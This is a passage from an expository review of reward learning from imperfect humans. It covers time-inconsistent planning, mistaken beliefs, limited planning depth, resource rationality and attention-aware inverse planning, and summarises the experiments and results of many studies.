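Adapting their gym example shows how. The naive planner buys a membership and goes home, because to her buying looks better than not buying by 1, but exercising then looks worse than going home by 1. Suppose another woman enjoys buying a membership (worth 1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1), and gets no later benefit from it. Her two comparisons also come out at 1 and −1, so the two women would behave identically, even with Boltzmann noise. A patient adviser would urge the first woman to exercise, since the benefits (30) outweigh the drawbacks (16), but would tell the second not to bother.

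The theorem covers almost every environment that ends within a fixed number of steps. For any true reward function, some other reward function produces the same behaviour in the impatient person but makes a different plan best for a patient one, unless the two discount curves shrink a reward by the same proportion over the first step. The result concerns behaviour in one environment. A sensible prior could help in this case, since few people enjoy paying for gym memberships, but any distinction between the two women would then come from the prior alone, because they behave the same way.

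### Why biased behaviour can be more informative

Chan and colleagues tested whether a perfectly rational person is the easiest to learn from. They used simulated people because scoring a learner requires knowing the true reward function.

The experiment used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, each at one of four levels, which made 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with one of these reward functions and one bias then acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner was given the type and strength of the person's bias and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Its score was the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A learner that gives the true reward function a probability of 1 scores 0, one that gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores about 4.2, and one that puts nearly all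 its probability on a wrong candidate can score much worse.

With enough data, every bias except the prospect-theory distortion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a rational person. After 30 steps, strong optimists were the most informative, followed by people with n at 0.1 in the illusion-of-control formula, and then people with ordinary Boltzmann noise, with β at 10. Setting n to 0.1 produces something close to the opposite of the illusion, since the person treats an 80% chance as about 53%. These rankings take each bias at its best strength, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

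Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward function than rational behaviour, which is often the same under many different reward functions. In a simulated motorway merge, each driver had one of four levels of concern for speed, which a learner had to infer from their driving. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in roughly the same way, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 expected from guessing evenly. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

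A choice between two options shows the same effect. Suppose the first option is worth 1, 2 or 3 units and the second is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first, so her choices never reveal which of the three values is right. Someone who follows the Boltzmann model with β at 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so the learner can infer the value from enough choices, but only if it has the correct β.

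Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed Boltzmann noise with β at 10 when the person had some other bias. This error lowered the learner's score far more than switching from any correctly modelled bias to another did. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. For example, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is beyond the distance she plans for. The learner assumes that she considered both, and infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

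Such errors compound because Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from each step. If every step looks 1.3 times as likely under one wrong reward function as under the right one, the evidence after 30 steps favours the wrong one by about 2,600 to 1. The prior can score better because it does not favour the wrong function so strongly.

An imperfect model could still help the learner, however. In many cases the learner did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when a person planned only a few steps ahead and the learner assumed that she discounted future rewards steeply, or the other way round. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to use rough findings from psychology. But each simulated person had only one bias, and the learner usually assumed the right kind. Real people have a mixture of biases, some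 of which nobody has described yet.

These results are a reason to model biases even where they seem harmless. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would help only if the robot had a precise model of their short-sightedness.

### Mistaken beliefs about how the world works

People can also plan well with a wrong idea of what their actions do. A driver who skids on an icy road may want to stay in her lane but misjudge how the car will respond. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine model such a person as choosing nearly the best actions for the world as she imagines it. They keep the Boltzmann formula but replace the true transition rule with the one she believes in, which they estimate from her behaviour.

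The method starts with tasks whose goals the researchers already know, such as steering to a marked spot. An algorithm looks for the transition rule under which the person's actions would have been near-optimal for those goals. The researchers can then put this rule into the human model and infer what the person wants in a new task. Behaviour alone would not be enough, but when the goal is known, an action that leads away from it means the person either misunderstands the controls or slipped.

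One known task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs. Someone who believed that every button led straight to the target might press any of them, so this belief could explain whatever she did. With several targets, a single set of beliefs has to explain behaviour aimed at different places. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people only confuse real actions with one another, such as pressing "left" when they mean "down". The assumption helped when the confusion was the same everywhere on the map, but had mixed effects when it varied from place to place.

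The appendix to *Where Do You Think You're Going?* describes a simulated user who ignores inertia when moving a dot to a target. She believes the arrow keys set the dot's speed, when they accelerate it, so the dot swings back and forth around the target or leaves the screen. The paper's algorithm correctly recovered her belief. In another simulation, a standard IRL method failed to learn the user's reward function when it assumed she knew the true rules, but learned it accurately when it used the beliefs the algorithm had estimated. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

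The researchers then had twelve human participants play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. They often crashed, and the algorithm found that their play would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. An assistance program then worked out where each key press would have taken the craft if the player's estimated beliefs about the game had been correct, and chose the action that came closest to producing that result in the real game. With this help, the players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

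This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs are useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them. The assistance lowered the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any beginner. Players may have understood the game's speed but been unable to react in time. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people who know the rules perfectly might still plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much computing. The players' goals were known throughout, so only the simulations tested whether the method can recover what someone wants.

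Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, asked whether beliefs like these affect the feedback people give on someone else's plans, as raters and supervisors do. They recruited 211 people, mostly undergraduates, to help a cartoon elf cross a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. They told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable, and the rest that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not learn from the results.

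After rating how likely the elf was to slip on a path beside the holes, each participant gave feedback by choosing between two plans, correcting a plan by dragging points on its path, and placing obstacles that stopped the elf and made it replan. Placing obstacles was the study's version of an off-switch. The researchers scored each response by how closely the resulting path matched the best route for slippery ground rather than for stable ground. They also varied whether the map showed grass or ice. The table gives the effect of the "stable" instructions relative to the "slippery" ones, in standard deviations.

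| Map | Rated risk of slipping | Feedback, by way of rated risk (95% interval) | Feedback, by other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.33 | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.48 |
| Ice | −0.92 | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) | −0.66 |

The instructions made people rate the path as safer and give feedback that favoured shorter, riskier routes. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, this effect on feedback is well supported. It is less clear how much of it came from beliefs about slipping. On the icy map, about two thirds of the effect was not explained by changes in the risk rating. Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, although the instructions described the ground and did not recommend a route. A single question may also have been too crude to measure what people believed.

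Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference in how strongly beliefs affected comparisons, corrections and off-switch interventions. The effects may still differ, but the result gives an engineer no reason to expect that switching from one type of feedback to another would remove the problem. If a rater wrongly thinks a shortcut is dangerous, she may reject a plan that uses it, drag the path away from it, or stop the robot before it gets there. In each case, a learner that assumes she knows the shortcut is safe could infer that she prefers longer routes.

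The experiment measured feedback but did not fit a reward function to it, so it cannot show how wrong a learner's inferences would be. The two sets of instructions also differed much more than people's beliefs do in most everyday misunderstandings. Shaheen and colleagues cite Ze Gong and Yu Zhang (2020), who showed that a learner that ignores a person's false beliefs can infer the opposite of what that person prefers. They also cite a 2025 study by Sylee Dandekar and colleagues, in which people's choices between two behaviours depended on what they believed the AI agent could do.

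## Limited time to think: planning depth and the cost of computation

A person can have accurate beliefs and still choose badly, because working out the consequences of each option takes time. A chess player may know all the rules, but if each side has about 30 legal moves per turn, there are 810,000 possible sequences for the next four moves, and she can examine only a few of them. If she walks into a checkmate four moves away, a reward-learning algorithm that assumes she examined every sequence can only attribute her choice to a desire to lose or a random error.

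### The value of a decision minus the cost of reaching it

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people are boundedly rational. They often settle for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing, because finding the best one would take more calculation than they can manage. Ho and Griffiths describe how AI researchers later gave this idea a mathematical form, called bounded optimality. These researchers looked for the best algorithm that a machine with limited computing power could use to choose an action, rather than for the best action itself. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied the same standard to people in a 2020 article on resource rationality.

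In this theory, a strategy h is any procedure for thinking and then acting. A person is resource-rational if she uses the strategy with the highest value of

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is how good her decisions turn out to be, and the second is what it costs her to reach them. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), the cost covers all the time and mental resources that a strategy ties up until the person stops thinking, valued at what else she could have done with them. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) uses a simpler cost, λ × N, where N is the number of planning operations (such as imagining one possible next state) and λ is the cost of each.

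Some well-known biases are the best strategies available to a person when thinking takes time and effort. Suppose a woman guesses the price of a used bicycle by starting from an irrelevant number she has just seen, which is $100 too low. Each round of thinking halves her remaining error. She loses one point for every dollar of error and 10 points for every round. The first three rounds save her 50, 25 and 12.5 points, so they are worthwhile, but a fourth would save only 6.25. She therefore stops after three rounds, with a guess that is $12.50 too low and still anchored to the number she started from.

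If time pressure raises the cost of a round to 30 points, she stops after one round with a guess that is $50 too low. If the penalty for an error doubles, she continues to the fourth round. The theory predicts how the bias changes with time pressure and the stakes, which a list of known biases would not. A learner that used the theory could treat her low guess as unfinished thinking rather than as a sign of what a bicycle is worth to her.

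Ho and Griffiths give another example, people's tendency to focus on extreme outcomes. Take a bet with a 1% chance of losing $1,000, an average loss of $10. Someone who imagines ten random outcomes will miss the loss about nine times out of ten, and will otherwise overestimate the average loss at least tenfold. Imagining extreme outcomes more often than they happen biases these estimates, but it can also make them vary much less.

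The theory requires only that people have picked up good strategies through learning or evolution. They don't have to work out the best strategy before each decision, since finding it could easily take longer than the decision itself.

### What a choice reveals depends on how far the person looked

Suppose a path to the left has a reward of 3 after one step. A path to the right leads, after four steps, to something worth either 10 or 1 to the person, and a learner considers the two values equally likely. The person can work out which value is correct by thinking four steps ahead, but she ignores anything beyond the point where she stops thinking ahead. She takes the left path.

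- A learner that assumes she looked four steps ahead rules out 10, because she would have gone right.
- A learner that gives equal odds to two steps and four steps is more careful. If the right path is worth 10, she goes left only if she looked two steps ahead, which has a probability of 1/2. If it is worth 1, she goes left for certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is worth 10 falls to 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.
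- A learner that knows she looks only two steps ahead learns nothing, because she would have gone left either way. The probability stays at 1/2.

The learner that was unsure how far ahead she looks also raises its probability that she looks only two steps ahead, from 1/2 to 2/3.

Boltzmann noise is a poor substitute for a limit on planning. With β at 1, someone who knew that the right path was worth 10 would go left less than once in a thousand choices. After seeing the person go left, the learner would therefore lower its probability that the right path is worth 10 to about 0.1%. A lower β would keep that probability higher, but would also predict mistakes in easy choices that the person always gets right.

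A second choice can help to show whether she dislikes what is on the right or failed to see it. Moving the prize closer would be a weak test, because an impatient person would also go right. A better test keeps the distance the same and makes the route easier to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue star when the orange one takes a harder search, even though the best route to it is no longer than before. A Boltzmann model cannot explain the switch, because its probabilities depend only on how good each action really is, not on how hard that is to discover.

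### Planning a little, acting, and planning again

People rarely plan everything and then act. They think a few steps ahead, carry out that much, and think again. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a human model that works this way:

1. The simulated person draws a search budget at random, which limits how many possible situations she will examine. Medium budgets are the most common and very large ones are rare.
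2. She searches from where she is, usually examining whichever situation seems to lie on the cheapest route to her goal. Her judgement of this is noisy.
3. When the budget runs out or she finds the goal, she acts on the plan she has so far.
4. When the plan ends, or something unexpected happens, she draws a new budget and searches again.

One of their tests is a maze with three coloured gems, locked doors, and keys that work only once. A gem may lie behind two doors. Someone who doesn't look far enough ahead uses her only key on the first door and gets stuck at the second.

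The learner keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As the person moves, the learner gives more weight to the guesses that predicted her moves and less to the others. It extends a guess only when its plan runs out, so it doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance, which standard IRL usually does.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with a Boltzmann learner in four settings. The table shows the share of problems in which each learner ranked the true goal first after observing three quarters of the path. They also tested a Boltzmann learner that received the whole path in advance and used it to select which states to concentrate on. Nobody could use this version in practice, but it shows how the Boltzmann model performs when computation is less of an obstacle.

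| Setting | Possible goals | Limited planning | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, path seen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi picking up a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Gems behind locked doors | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann learner failed in the larger settings mainly because its calculations did not converge. The version that saw the path beforehand did at least as well as the limited-planning learner in all four settings, although in the gem puzzle it trailed until late in the path. The limited-planning learner's advantage in this table is therefore mostly speed. The simulated people who made mistakes also followed the planning model this learner assumed, which should have helped it.

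The results with real people are more relevant, though the samples were tiny. Five people produced 30 paths each. At the same point in the path, the learner identified the true goal 79% of the time for gems and 73% for blocks, compared with 33% and 20% by guessing. In another pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through the gem maze and judged the goal as each unfolded. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-planning learner and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann learner that was given the path beforehand. When someone turned back to fetch a missed key, the Boltzmann learner still gave a high probability to the gem that person had been approaching, because it models undoing earlier moves as fairly likely noise.

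*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of error to this model. A person may be confused about her goal for a while, as when she means to spell "pear" and stacks the blocks as "paer". She may also accidentally do the wrong thing, such as dropping a block. The researchers showed one group 16 paths through the gem maze and another group ten of 16 block-stacking sequences, pausing each one to ask which goals were most likely. They analysed answers from 18 people in the first experiment and 27 in the second, and the full model's inferences correlated with the average answers at 0.87 and 0.86.

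The failed plans show most clearly why limits on planning matter. In one sequence, an agent that wants the red gem uses a key on the first door and can then no longer reach the gem. People identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the door opened, even though they could see that the agent would never reach it. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. An assistant that reasoned this way would abandon a person's goal when she most needed help with it.

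The Boltzmann model did well on short-sighted plans in the block experiment. Alanqary and colleagues think this is because the agent had to undo only one or two actions, which looks much like random noise. Limits on planning therefore matter most when a bad plan runs for a long time before it fails, or when the person cannot undo it.

Both experiments tested how people interpret mistakes in paths that the researchers designed to contain the kinds of mistake in their model. The researchers also fitted each model's settings to the participants' answers, though the full model kept its advantage across most other settings. The results are good evidence that people make allowances for limited planning in others, but not good evidence of how often people make these mistakes themselves.

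### Estimating how long a person thought

Jacob and colleagues treat the amount of thinking as a hidden quantity, which they call a latent inference budget, and estimate it together with the reward function. Each person or group has its own distribution of budgets. The learner calculates the probability of an action by averaging over the budgets the person might have had.

The learner would be slow if it had to repeat the whole planning calculation for every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using "anytime" algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. A search that runs for 20 steps also produces the answers it would have given after 1, 2 or 10 steps, so a single run covers every budget up to 20.

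They tested the method on simulated agents in mazes, people describing colours to each other, and chess games. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the agent's next step, the colour a speaker had in mind, or a player's next move. The baseline was a Boltzmann model in the mazes and the colour game. In chess it was a search model in which players differ in how much they trust their first impression of a move.

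| Task | What the budget limits | Budget model | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | Steps of look-ahead | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | Rounds of reasoning about the listener | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | Rounds of reasoning about the listener | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | Positions examined | 44.17% | 43.77% |

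The large gain is in the mazes, where five simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and followed the budget model exactly. The learner recovered each agent's planning depth almost perfectly, while the fitted Boltzmann parameter was about the same for all five. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came from the inferred rewards, though the agents' choices were also partly random and so could not be fully predicted. Even in these ideal conditions, the learner seems to have inferred the agents' planning depth more accurately than their rewards.

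The gains with human data are very small, and the Boltzmann model predicted better in one of the colour comparisons. This is partly because a model with no reasoning about the listener already scored 83.3% in the colour game, which left little room for improvement. In chess, the researchers assumed that everyone wants to win, so the result concerns predicting behaviour, not inferring unknown goals.

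The estimated budgets are more encouraging than the accuracy figures. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to describe colours literally, while the stronger ones sometimes considered which other colours the listener might pick by mistake. The budgets thus varied with things that ought to affect how much people think, although the model had no information about what to expect from each group.

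Zhi-Xuan, Alanqary and their colleagues draw the budget at random, and Jacob and colleagues fit it to the data. None of the three methods assumes that people choose their budgets well, so all three would still be usable if people turned out to be boundedly rational but not resource-rational.

### How far ahead people plan

We can learn little about how a person planned from their choices alone. In a route-finding task with only eight possible routes, a person can examine the map in more than 2.7 billion different orders. Frederick Callaway and colleagues therefore devised a task in which people do much of their planning with a mouse, and reported the results in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (2018). The resource-rational model predicted people's planning more accurately than earlier models did, and also captured how their planning changed with the structure of the task.

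In a later version of the task, the player moves a spider three steps across a web. Each place on the web hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four equally likely. Players can click on a place to see its value before they move, but each click makes them wait three seconds. The researchers compared players' clicks with those of an optimal planner that balances the waiting against the points. They also compared them with 48 combinations of simpler rules, such as giving up on a path after a big loss or looking only a certain number of steps ahead.

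Over four experiments, people's clicks broadly followed the optimal planner, which explained them better than any single simple rule. People used a rule where it worked and changed their approach where it didn't. They consistently differed from the planner by more often examining places in the order they would reach them.

He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, also found that people quickly adjust how much they plan to the cost and benefit of planning, and that they probably learn to do so from experience. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, added a penalty for planning to the Bellman equation and found that people's reaction times in two experiments fitted the modified equation. In a 2023 study cited by Jacob and colleagues, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found that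 expertise increases planning depth in games. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) extends the resource-rational approach to the bottlenecks in solving mathematical problems.

A learner therefore shouldn't assign each person a fixed planning depth. Someone who looks one step ahead when choosing a sandwich may look ten years ahead when buying a house, and a depth estimated from her sandwich choices would make her choice of house look accidental. The learner should also account for which routes she explores. If she stops considering a route because its first step loses 10 points, she never sees the 50 points beyond it, so her rejection of the route isn't evidence that she doesn't want them.

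### Whether the cost of thinking can be measured

In resource rationality, any strategy a person uses is optimal under some cost function, such as one that assigns zero cost to that strategy and a very high cost to all others. A researcher who chooses the cost function after seeing the behaviour can therefore explain almost anything, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate planners.

What a learner infers can also depend on which of several plausible computation costs it assumes. In the two-path example, suppose the person has learned that distant prizes are worth 10 to her one time in ten and 1 otherwise. If she doesn't look ahead, the right path is worth 1.9 to her on average, so she goes left and takes the 3. Looking two steps further would gain her 7 one time in ten, or 0.7 on average, so looking is worthwhile only if each extra step costs less than 0.35. Suppose she goes left.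 A learner that assumes a cost of 0.3 per step infers that she looked and that the prize is not worth 10 to her. A learner that assumes 0.4 infers that she didn't look, and learns nothing about the prize.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that resource rationality could in theory supply a prior on how people plan, by treating many biases as optimal in the environments where humans evolved. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false. A habit that helped our ancestors leave more children may not help a person get what they want now. But the objection about goals is weaker for strategies that people learn during their own lives, and the participants in He and colleagues' study adjusted their planning within a single experiment.

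Defenders can reply that researchers can fix the cost in advance. They can measure it in one task and use the same figure to predict behaviour in another, or set it themselves, as with the three-second wait in the spider task. If a longer wait reduces planning by about as much as the theory predicts, the theory has passed a test it could have failed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats resource rationality as a way to generate hypotheses about biases that experiments can then check.

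They also argue that it gives a learner a strong but flexible prior, which may avoid the problem that makes a preference for simple explanations fail. It excludes a person who systematically plans against her own wants, since no sensible cost of computation would make that her best strategy. It also gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought, as the two paths suggest it should. We can rule out the 10 if someone goes left after looking four steps ahead, but we learn nothing if they go left without looking.

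This reply works best in the laboratory. Experimenters reward people with points, so they know roughly what each outcome is worth and can infer the cost of thinking from how much people plan. Reward learning usually has to estimate the rewards and the cost of thinking together. If every reward and every cost doubled, a resource-rational person would behave the same way. Someone who spends five seconds on a pension form may find such forms exhausting, or she may not care about her pension. To tell which, a learner would need a separate measure of the cost of thinking about the form, and the cost of waiting three seconds in a spider game may be a poor guide to it.

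The tendency to look at places in the order of travel might reflect some further mental effort that researchers have not identified. A theorist could fit the clicks better by adding a penalty for jumping ahead, but this would support the theory only if the same penalty also predicted something new, such as slower answers when people have to plan backwards from a goal. The number of possible penalties is growing as the models become more realistic. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) sets out a framework in which even what a person remembers can be part of the trade-off.

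People may also plan less well than their time and mental resources allow. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* is about finding planning strategies that people can use to make better choices, which would be pointless if they already planned as well as they could. A reward learner that assumed they did would mistake a lack of training for a lack of interest. For example, if a novice investor never checks a fund's fees because nobody has told her that they add up, the learner would infer that checking takes her a lot of effort or that she doesn't much mind losing the money.

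## Limited attention: planning with part of the scene left out

People simplify a problem by leaving objects out of it, as well as by limiting how many steps ahead they think. A driver overtaking a lorry thinks about the lorry and the car behind her, and may not know afterwards whether a van was parked on the verge. If the van made no difference to her plan, her driving looks normal. But if she left out a patch of ice, a reward learner that assumes she saw it has to attribute her driving over it to some other cause.

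### Choosing what to represent

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the simplified picture that a person plans with a construal. Their theory, value-guided construal, came out in *Nature* in 2022 and is a form of resource rationality. A person picks a subset c of the objects in the scene, finds the best plan for a world that contains only those objects, and carries out that plan in the real world. The value of representation (VOR) of a construal is

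VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where π_c is the plan, U(π_c) is what it earns in the real world, and |c| is the number of objects in the construal.

Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes in which a person loses one point for each step and, in the model, one for each obstacle she keeps in mind. Later losses are slightly discounted. Suppose an obstacle lies across the direct route and the shortest way round takes 14 steps. If she leaves the obstacle out, her plan runs into it, and in the model she keeps pushing against it and losing points, for a total of about −100. If she includes it, she loses about 13 points on the detour and 1 for keeping the obstacle in mind, for a total of about −14. Including a second obstacle in a far corner would lower the total to about −15 without improving her route, so the best construal contains only the first.

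The model applies a Boltzmann rule to these values, with so little noise that a construal is about 22,000 times as likely as one worth a point less. The probability that she notices an obstacle is the total probability of the construals that include it.

An obstacle can matter even if she never goes near it. If it blocks what would otherwise be the shortest corridor, she has to represent it to choose a different one. These "critical" obstacles help distinguish the theory from the simpler idea that people remember what they passed.

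### What people noticed in the mazes

Across five experiments, 825 people recruited online moved a dot to a goal through mazes with obstacles shaped like Tetris pieces. In the first experiment, participants completed twelve mazes with seven obstacles each and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. In the second, the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so people had to plan in advance. The third used four mazes with critical obstacles. Half of the participants rated their awareness, and the other half saw two possible positions for an obstacle and chose the one they remembered. In the last two experiments, people could see an obstacle only by hovering over it with the mouse before they set off, so the researchers could record planning as it happened.

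The theory's predictions were related to people's responses on every measure. Ho and colleagues also compared the theory with rival predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal and how often a standard search algorithm would run into it. They put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. The table shows how much the fit worsened each time, measured by AIC, a score that penalises extra predictors. Larger numbers mean that the predictor contributed more to the fit.

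| Experiment and measure | People | Removing the construal prediction | Removing the most useful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles visible throughout: awareness | 161 | 499 | 1,080 |
| Obstacles disappear: awareness on full trials | 162 | 280 | 508 |
| Critical obstacles: correct recall | 78 | 112 | 6 |
| Critical obstacles: awareness | 78 | 484 | 72 |
| Mouse, first set of mazes: looked or not | 167 | 292 | 163 |
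| Mouse, critical mazes: looked or not | 179 | 181 | 94 |

In the first two rows, the most useful predictor was how close a person's own path came to the obstacle. People may simply notice the obstacles they pass, and those mazes were not designed to separate that effect from the effect of planning. In mazes designed to separate the two, the theory did much better than its rivals.

As a further check, one control group looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot. Another followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. The theory still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers accounted for what both control groups remembered.

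This is good evidence that people attend to what matters for their plans, at least in small mazes with little to look at. It doesn't explain how people find good construals, which Ho and colleagues leave to future research. Their program made a plan for each of the 128 possible construals of a maze with seven obstacles.

The theory on its own is fairly reassuring for reward learning, because someone who leaves out only what would not change her plan behaves as if she had noticed everything. Ordinary IRL would usually interpret her correctly, but it is more likely to misinterpret her when habit also affects what she notices.

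### The driver who overlooks ice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add such habits to the theory. Their example is a driver from North Dakota who has learned to look out for ice, and one from southern California who may have a habit of ignoring it. Each kind of object gets a weight λ, which is positive if the person tends to notice that kind and negative if she tends to ignore it. The probability that she uses construal C is

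P(C) ∝ exp(VOR(C) + λ_ice × ice patches in C + λ_cone × cones in C + λ_parked × parked cars in C)

Attention-aware inverse planning means estimating these weights from behaviour:

1. For each possible construal, the learner works out the best plan and how likely the observed path would be under it.
2. It multiplies this by the probability of that construal under a candidate set of weights, and adds up the results.
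3. It repeats this for every observed path, and looks for the weights that make the whole set of paths most likely.

Banerjee and colleagues begin with a driving grid. The driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. The driver also loses 1 point for each move forward and 2 for each diagonal move. Ice has no penalty of its own, but the car slips left or right on it 40% of the time.

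Suppose an ice patch has a cone on each side, and the driver has noticed the cones. She loses 4 points on average if she crosses the ice. If she loses only 2 by going round it, noticing the ice gains her 2 points, minus 1 for keeping it in mind. Without a bias, she notices the ice 73% of the time, but with a bias of λ_ice = −10, she notices it about once in 8,000 trips.

With parked cars in place of the cones, the driver loses 200 points if she slips, including the reward she would have earned for reaching the goal. Crossing the ice therefore loses her 80 points on average, which outweighs a bias of −10 but not one of −100. In one of the paper's grids, a driver with λ_ice at −10 crosses the first of two ice patches and avoids the second, while a driver with λ_ice at −100 crosses both and risks hitting parked cars.

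A learner that assumes the driver saw the ice between the cones has to explain why she accepted an average loss of 4 points to save 2. It might infer that she likes driving on ice or doesn't mind skidding into cones. A warning light would show whether the inference was right, because a driver who had overlooked the ice would steer round it, while one who didn't mind skidding would drive over it anyway. A safety system that wrongly inferred that a driver didn't mind skidding might turn off a warning she needed.

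### Recovering biases from simulated driving

To test the method, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with weights drawn at random between −50 and 50. Each driver made five trips through each of 25 road layouts, which gave the learner 125 trajectories per driver. The learner knew the rewards and had to estimate the three weights. Its estimates were accurate over a wide range for ice and cones, but less accurate for parked cars.

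Biases about parked cars are harder to recover because the penalty for a crash is so large. A driver with a parked car directly ahead gains nearly 200 points by noticing it, so she notices it whether λ_parked is −50 or 50. She steers round the car either way, and the learner can infer almost nothing about the weight from her path. A driver loses only 10 points for hitting a cone, so a modest bias is enough to make her hit one, and the learner can see the result.

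A bias that is hard to detect has therefore had little effect on the observed driving. It could still matter on a road where a parked car poses less risk, so the driver has less reason to notice it. The model also assumes that people are more likely to notice an object when ignoring it would be dangerous. Drivers sometimes pull out in front of a motorcycle they never saw, which the model could explain only with a very large bias.

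Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain inattention by adjusting the rewards. They generated 100 trajectories in one layout from a driver with λ_ice at −10. The IRL learner started with the true rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones. It could also adjust the driver's discount factor and the randomness of her choices.

Even its best fit was poor. Simulated drivers with the fitted settings moved more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. They also mostly used the first of two ice patches between cones, while the original driver used both about equally often. An even split makes sense if the driver had noticed neither patch, since a driver looking for ice would probably prefer one.

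The researchers chose this layout to show that IRL can fail, so the result doesn't measure how often it does. A learner that could assign a separate reward to every move in every square could have matched the trajectories, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner matches any behaviour. But those rewards would have been little use in a layout with the ice somewhere else.

The last test used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The researchers picked scenes in which one car had to deal with others, for example by merging or giving way. A neural network trained to drive in a simulator controlled that car, while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. To imitate limited attention, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the network. In one highway scene, the network drove almost normally when it could see only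 the vehicle ahead. When it could see only a vehicle behind, it headed straight for its destination and crashed.

The weights in this test described a vehicle's position relative to the driver's heading, its direction of travel, and whether it was approaching. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers and report that the method reliably recovered all three weights from 80 nine-second trajectories per driver. That is 12 minutes of driving, about the least the method needed. Estimating one driver's weights took three and a half minutes on a laptop, after the researchers had calculated the value of each construal on a larger computer.

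The method can therefore handle realistic traffic, but only with a drastic simplification. With 15 other vehicles, a driver has 15 possible construals if they can attend to only one vehicle, and 32,768 if they can attend to any combination. The drivers also chose a construal at the start and kept it for the whole trip, so none of them noticed a hazard partway through.

More importantly, although the recorded movements came from real traffic, every driver in these tests was simulated, with biases that followed the model the learner assumed. The learner also knew what each driver wanted, which is what reward learning is supposed to find out. If the rewards are unknown as well, a driver who hits a cone may have overlooked it or may not care about cones, so the learner has to estimate the driver's biases and rewards together.

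### Inferring wants and construals together

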